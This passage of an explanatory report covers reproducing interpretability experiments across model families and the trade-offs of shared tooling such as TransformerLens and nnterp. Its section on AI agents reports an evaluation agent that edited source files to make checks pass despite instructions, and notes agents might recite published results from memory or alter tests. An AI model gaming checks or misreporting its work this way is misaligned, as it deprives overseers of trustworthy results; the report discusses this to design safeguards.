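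The two counts use different units, however. In Qwen, the experiment seems to have removed key-value heads. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, one of these serves six of the twelve query heads in a layer, so removing it disables half of that layer's attention. Counting query heads in both models changes the comparison:

| Task | Pythia 1.4B | Qwen2.5 1.5B, as reported | Qwen2.5 1.5B, in query heads |
|---|---|---|---|
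| Choosing the right name | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Repeating a pattern | 22 | 6 | Up to 36 |
| Recalling facts known at every size | 50 | 1 | 6 |

Only the result for facts still favours Qwen, and that test gave Pythia sentences to complete but gave Qwen questions to answer. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, the critical head for names and for facts was in the first layer, where damage could affect almost any task. Venkatesh's control removed a random head in a middle layer, so it doesn't rule out general damage. Measuring how well the model predicts ordinary text without the critical head would be a better control.

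In the unmodified models, the logit for the right name was only 0.29 to 1.37 higher than for the wrong one, compared with about 3.5 higher in GPT-2 small in the earlier name-mover experiment. The different prompts may fully explain this gap. But such a small difference in Pythia 6.9B would also justify checking the set-up by printing the tokens and the top predictions before removing any heads.

Venkatesh notes that the two families also differ in training data and tokenizer, and that isolating the effect of grouped-query attention would require matched models with and without it. Dotsinski and colleagues found weak specialisation among the heads of Llama 3.1 8B, which also uses grouped-query attention, and this is some evidence against his explanation. One head in layer 27 strongly supported the false statement in the prompt, while several heads contributed support for the true fact. The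 task and method were different, so this is not a direct test, but it shows that grouped-query attention does not reliably produce concentrated circuits.

### Replications by AI agents

Researchers have begun to give AI agents the repetitive work of running the same experiment on many models. In *Mechanist* (2026), three systems received claims from 16 recent interpretability papers, without the papers or their code, and designed and ran their own tests. A human panel and two language models judged the work. The Mechanist system scored 92.2% for executing experiments and 86.5% for analysing the results. It outperformed Claude Code with Opus 4.8 by about 9% to 13% and an older system, AI Scientist, by 31% to 38%.

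These scores measure the quality of the work. Withholding a paper from an agent does not guarantee an independent test. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) shows that GPT-5 can describe the name circuit of GPT-2 small from memory and list individual heads, including heads 6 and 9 of layer 9 as name movers. An agent with this knowledge could report the published heads even if its own experiment failed. Transfer to a new family is a better test because the agent can't look up or remember the heads in a model that nobody has studied.

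Agents' reports also need to match their code. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) presents an automated checker that runs the code behind interpretability studies. The code often failed to run. In a replication of a study on how a model predicts acronyms, the agent claimed to evaluate the circuit with a correlation between logits, but the evaluation script was missing. The checker also found faults in human work, such as an invalid notebook file in the code for a study of how models represent characters' beliefs.

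### Telling a real difference from a faulty port

An experiment can fail to transfer even if the code is correct and the models work alike, because its settings or units may not be equivalent. The single direction in GPT-2 small and the key-value heads in Qwen are examples. These checks help to separate the possible causes:

| Check | Suggests a problem with the experiment | Suggests a difference between models |
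|---|---|---|
| Run the new code on the original model | The original result is missing | The original result appears |
| Swap an activation with itself, then swap the full state | Either test fails | Both pass |
| Run the new model without an intervention | It can't do the task on these prompts | It does the task as well as the original model |
| Search layers, strengths and numbers of dimensions on separate prompts | The effect returns | The effect stays absent |
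| Use units of the same size | The difference shrinks | The difference remains |
| Repeat with another kind of intervention | The two interventions disagree | They agree |

The first check tests only the code that both models share, so it can't replace tests of the hooks on the new model. A positive control on the new model is particularly useful. In the Mixtral experiment, the effect of the whole layer served as this control and showed that the hooks worked before the intervention on a single expert failed.

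If the interventions disagree, as they did for Qwen's attention layers, at least one of them doesn't measure what the researcher thinks it does. A new intervention that distinguishes between the proposed explanations is more useful than testing more models. For Qwen, researchers could restore early attention while holding the outputs of later MLPs at their corrupted values. If the model still recovered the correct answer, the attention outputs would be carrying the fact independently of those MLPs.

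The original finding may also be narrower than it seems. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits found on one variant of a task worked on another variant in fewer than half of the pairs tested. Dotsinski and colleagues found that changing the attention of the published heads in GPT-2 small did little for topics that were rare in the original data, more than half of which was about vehicles or computers. Steering vectors vary similarly, and can have the opposite of the intended effect on some prompts, according to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026). If a result varies this much within GPT-2, a failure to reproduce it in Llama is evidence about Llama only if the failure is larger than that variation.

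The available evidence does not always show whether a finding held. *Beyond Patching* (2026) identifies nine heads in Pythia 160M that several tasks appear to share, but ablating them had no more effect on two gender tasks than ablating random heads. The paper suggests two explanations, that Pythia differs from GPT-2 and that Pythia's gradients are too noisy for the method. Swapping each head directly, without gradients, would separate these explanations. If the nine heads still had no more effect than random ones, gradient noise could not be the reason.

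A finding can also be reproduced only in part. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce, on open models, the finding that a language model chooses a rhyme at the line break before it writes the next line. The researchers reproduced the shape of the original curve but not the mechanism, because they did not find the features for planned words that were supposed to explain the curve. They had to guess the steering strengths, which the original publication did not report. They report the results for the curve and the mechanism separately, which is more informative than a single verdict on the experiment.

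To find the cause of a real difference, researchers need models that differ in as few respects as possible. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compares a baseline with models that gain layers during training and models that run some layers repeatedly. Function-vector heads mattered in all of them, but the grown and looped models depended more on induction heads. Published families such as Llama and Qwen differ in data, tokenizer, architecture and training all at once, so comparing them can show that a mechanism differs but not which of these factors is responsible.

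## What researchers gain and risk from common interfaces

To find out whether Llama, Qwen and Gemma share a mechanism, a researcher has to run equivalent experiments on all three. With a common interface such as TransformerLens or nnterp, most of the code stays the same, but the results also depend on the library's defaults and mappings. Attaching hooks to each model's own code takes longer, but the researcher can reach any module and has to read that code, which makes it harder to overlook, for instance, that Pythia runs attention and the MLP in parallel.

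### Less code to write and repair

Dumas argues that without a shared interface, researchers either accept the limits of a single tool or maintain separate code for different architectures. He also expects shared intervention code to make replication easier. Dumas is arguing for a library he developed, but there is outside evidence that the errors it should prevent are common.

*The Story is Not the Science* examined 30 interpretability projects, 10 by human researchers and 20 by AI agents. More than 90% failed at least one reproducibility check, often because of problems with model loading, tensor shapes or the software environment. One agent's code for patching attention heads had mismatched shapes, and one human project had an API compatibility problem. Standard accessors and a tested loader should prevent many of these errors.

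The 90% figure needs some caution because it combines human and AI work, and a project failed a check if any one of three automated runs found a fault. The study shows that researchers could save a lot of repair work. However, it doesn't compare projects that used a common library with projects that wrote their own hooks, so it doesn't show how much of that work a common interface would save.

Checking somebody else's code is also slow. Human reviewers in the same study spent an average of 2.2 hours on each project, and often more than three hours on projects by human researchers. Familiar function names would presumably shorten reviews, since a reviewer who knows TransformerLens can recognise a swap without learning a new set of hooks.

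Common interfaces also help people enter the field. Callum McDougall calls TransformerLens invaluable to the creation of ARENA, a curriculum that includes interpretability exercises. His comment supports the developers' funding request on Manifund, so it is a testimonial and doesn't measure the library's effect.

### Shared bugs and shared fixes

When many researchers use one library, a single fault can affect all of them. TransformerLens' release notes describe an update that "greatly improves model implementation accuracy" and includes changes to the forward pass of the shared attention code. Everyone who upgraded got the improvement, but experiments with earlier versions had used the less accurate code.

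A mistake in a shared library would affect more papers than one in a private script, but more people would be likely to find it. Sheikh Abdur Raheem Ali writes on Manifund that more than 500 public code repositories rely on TransformerLens, including some from Meta, Redwood Research and METR. After a fix, somebody still has to rerun the affected experiments to correct published results. This is easier if the library's developers list the affected models and versions with each fix.

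Researchers who work directly on Hugging Face's code are still exposed to shared faults, because they all depend on that code. Its change from tuples to tensors affected researchers who had written their own hooks, while nnterp's accessors handle both formats. The choice of interface therefore partly determines whether one library's developers deal with such changes or every researcher does so separately.

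### Supported models and studied models

A library's list of supported models can influence which models researchers study. In one project in *The Story is Not the Science*, an AI agent was looking for circuits that represent uncertainty. Its code was set to switch to GPT-2 Medium if the first model failed to load, and a loading error triggered the switch. The human reviewers missed this reason and criticised the switch as unjustified.

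Ready-made research tools may have a similar influence. *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) compares GPT-2, OPT and Pythia. An earlier study had used published tuned lenses for the same three families. A tuned lens is a small trained map that turns a model's intermediate state into a prediction of the next word. The paper doesn't give the availability of these lenses as the reason for choosing the models, but training new ones for another family would have added work.

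This concentration also has causes other than common interfaces. Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 papers on what language models know about syntax. BERT alone accounted for 30% of the results, and four models for 62%. The review attributes BERT's dominance to its early release, strong performance and suitability for many questions. A library that makes newer models as easy to study as BERT could reduce the imbalance.

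There seems to be no count of how many causal experiments cover more than one model family. The closest figure from Graichen and colleagues is that 13% of the papers compared bidirectional models such as BERT with causal models such as GPT-2. That figure excludes papers that tested several families of the same type, such as GPT-2 and Llama, which are both causal models. Only 19% of the studies used interventions.

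*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar concentration across the wider field, with most work on image networks, BERT-based models and GPT-based models. Capable models also receive less attention than weaker ones. In 2024, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models scoring below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gives about 25%. They suggest that part of the reason is engineering barriers, which their own software addresses.

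The models a library supports are not a representative sample of language models, even when there are many of them. Trott compares this to cognitive science, whose studies have long overrepresented English speakers from Western, industrialised countries. Similarly, testing ten models descended from Llama would reveal little about language models in general. Researchers can reduce this problem by choosing models for their differences in architecture and training data before checking which ones their library supports.

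### The same name in every model

Uniform names can make models seem more alike than they are. According to Lin, standard hook points allow "apples-to-apples" comparisons across models. This is true only if the points hold equivalent quantities, and even then corresponding components may have different functions.

Trott distinguishes between describing one model and making a general claim about models. A list of head numbers can be enough to describe one model, but a general claim has to specify what should recur, such as a function or a relation between heads. A paper can use TransformerLens' names in its code and still state its conclusion as "heads that copy the correct name", so that another team can test it without assuming that head numbers match between models.

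Avoiding common interfaces would not remove the risk, because Hugging Face's own names, such as `post_attention_layernorm`, can mislead in the same way.

### TransformerLens after version 3.0

Published code can stop working when a library changes its interface. Many older TransformerLens scripts contain three elements that version 3.0 replaced:

| In an old script | Replacement | Plan for the next major version |
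|---|---|---|
| `HookedTransformer.from_pretrained` | `TransformerBridge.boot_transformers` | Removal |
| The short model name `"gpt2"` | `"openai-community/gpt2"` | Removal |
| `blocks.5.hook_resid_post` | `blocks.5.hook_out` | Removal under consideration |

Larson says the removal of `HookedTransformer` is intended but not yet official, and promises to tell users when it is, while TransformerLens' documentation already presents it as settled. Larson also says the layer of old hook names is there deliberately to help users migrate but takes real work to maintain, and lists its removal as a candidate for version 4.0. Code written for version 3.0 should keep working throughout the 3.x releases.

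These removals make sense because keeping the old loader indefinitely would take time away from the models that researchers now want to study, and old scripts can still run with an old version of the library. The removals mainly create work for people who want to extend an old experiment to a new model, since they have to convert the code and then check that it still reproduces the original result.

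Maintenance also depends on very few people. In 2025, Bryce Meyer, then the main maintainer of TransformerLens, asked on Manifund for $10,000 for two months' work on `TransformerBridge` and $3,000 for a second developer. The full goal of $30,000 would have funded Meyer's work on the library for the rest of the year. Neel Nanda, the library's creator, funded the first two months and disclosed that several of his projects would benefit. Meyer later reported that full-time development had funding until the end of the year.

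These are small sums for software that hundreds of projects use. When Meyer stepped back, Larson became the main maintainer in February 2026 and released version 3.0 about two months later, with Meyer's help. The handover might have failed if Larson had not been contributing since the previous autumn. Larson did not say in the announcement how the project has been funded since then.

interp-engine has a different kind of support. Lin expects to maintain it because Neuronpedia's own services run on it. That is a steadier motive than a two-month grant, although Neuronpedia's needs may then decide which features come first.

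### Hook names in other tools

Other tools have adopted TransformerLens' older names. SAELens uses them to record where a feature dictionary belongs, and candle_mi, an interpretability library written in Rust, copies names such as `blocks.5.attn.hook_pattern`. It also adds names for RWKV, a family of recurrent models for which it calculates a substitute for attention weights. It calls this substitute `hook_effective_attn`, so users are unlikely to confuse it with the softmax weights at `hook_pattern`.

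The shared hook names make it easier to move an experiment between tools, but TransformerLens has since changed its naming convention. candle_mi's list of standard names includes `blocks.5.hook_resid_post` but not the newer `blocks.5.hook_out`. If a name isn't on the list, candle_mi treats it as a custom hook point instead of raising an error. An intervention at `blocks.5.hook_out` would therefore never run, and the logits would stay the same, unless the model's code defines a custom point with that name. Reading an activation can be safer because candle_mi's `require` function raises an error if the model has not saved it.

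If TransformerLens removes its old hook names, they may remain in SAELens files and candle_mi scripts. Researchers who share a hook name should also state the version of the library that defines it.

### Duplicate libraries and independent checks

Several teams now write mappings for the same architectures. Some of this duplication is useful, even if it seems wasteful. Two libraries that share no code are unlikely to have the same bug, which is why Lin's comparisons could expose errors.

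Many libraries depend on the same underlying code. nnterp runs on NNsight, and so does *Interpreto* (2025), another library for explaining the behaviour of transformers. All three, like `TransformerBridge`, use Hugging Face's model code. If nnterp and `TransformerBridge` agree on the effect of a swap in Llama, an error in one library's mapping is less likely, but both results could still be affected by the same error in Hugging Face's code.

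`HookedTransformer` and interp-engine's default mode use their own implementations of the models' calculations, so they provide a more independent comparison. Removing `HookedTransformer` will make TransformerLens easier to maintain but will also remove one of these comparisons. Merging nnterp into NNsight, which Dumas is exploring, would save work without losing much independence.

### Adapters and experiments written by AI agents

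Developers expect AI agents to take over part of this work. Larson is building a tool that uses Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to generate the foundation of an adapter from the name of a Hugging Face architecture, and hopes the whole process can eventually be automated. Lin built interp-engine with AI assistance and expects researchers to use it through their own agents.

AI-written adapters could shorten the wait for tools to support new model families. The main risk is that an agent produces an adapter that passes the tests but labels a component incorrectly. It might also change the tests. In early runs for *The Story is Not the Science*, the agent that evaluated research sometimes edited source files to justify a pass, although it had been told not to. The researchers then restricted its access to the files.

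TransformerLens' *Tests*, a set of rules for AI coding agents, forbids agents to skip tests or mark them as expected failures just to pass the automated checks. The experience with the evaluation agent suggests that written rules are not enough. It would be safer to run the final tests from a copy the agent can't edit and to have a person compare the component names with the model's equations.

Agents also need current instructions. An undated guide for agents on skills.cat, *transformer lens interpretability*, still loads GPT-2 with `HookedTransformer`. An agent that follows it will produce code that needs converting when TransformerLens removes the class.

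If AI agents can write hooks for any model in minutes, common interfaces will save less time. But a hundred experiments with separately generated hooks would contain a hundred mappings to check. A shared library would then be useful more because its mappings can be carefully reviewed in one place than because it saves researchers from writing code.

### Keeping experiments usable

Researchers and developers have proposed or tried several remedies, each of which solves a different problem:

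| Remedy | What it helps with | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned environment | Running the original code with the same software | Old software may not support new models |
| Archived code and data | Finding steps that the paper leaves out | The archived code may not run |
| The same result in two libraries | Detecting a fault in one library | Both may depend on the same faulty code |
| Written standard | Moving an experiment between libraries | Every library has to implement it |

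A pinned environment fixes the exact version of every package. TransformerLens' developers now manage theirs with UV, which Larson prefers partly because it more predictably handles lock files, which list those exact versions. *Interpreto* gives minimum versions, such as Transformers 4.22 or later. This is convenient for installation, but the range includes versions from before and after the change to Llama's blocks in 4.54, so readers can't tell from it which version produced a particular result.

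For archived code, *The Story is Not the Science* proposes a package containing the research plan, the report, the code and data, and instructions for running the code. The plan lets a reviewer check whether the researchers changed their method after starting. Running the code also matters, because an automated evaluator agreed with human experts on more than 80% of judgments when it could run the code, but on only about 45% on average when it could neither run nor see it.

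According to *Position* (2026), a paper on reproducibility in machine learning, researchers often still don't release code or data. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* awards badges to papers that release them, and it has a track for reports in which researchers implement and validate one of its earlier papers. A similar track for interpretability would give people a reason to repeat a result in a second library. Lin already compares model outputs across libraries, but an experiment's conclusion can depend on prompts and metrics that such a comparison doesn't cover.

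For most papers, pinning the environment and archiving the code should come first, because both take little effort while the original setup still works. Repeating an experiment in a second library is most valuable when other researchers plan to build on the result, provided that the second library runs different model code.

A written standard is the least developed remedy. The closest attempt is the intervention graph of Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, which researchers could save as JSON. But the graph's operations correspond to PyTorch modules, so a graph for Llama would not automatically fit GPT-2. NNsight has since moved to sending source code. A standard for several model families would have to define components by their equations and token positions by their roles.

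No organisation appears to maintain such a standard. To test a draft, researchers could adapt a method from Raff, who, as *Position* recounts, tried to reimplement 255 machine-learning papers without consulting their official code. They would implement an intervention in another library using only its written definition, then compare the result with the original. Any question they had to ask would indicate a missing field.
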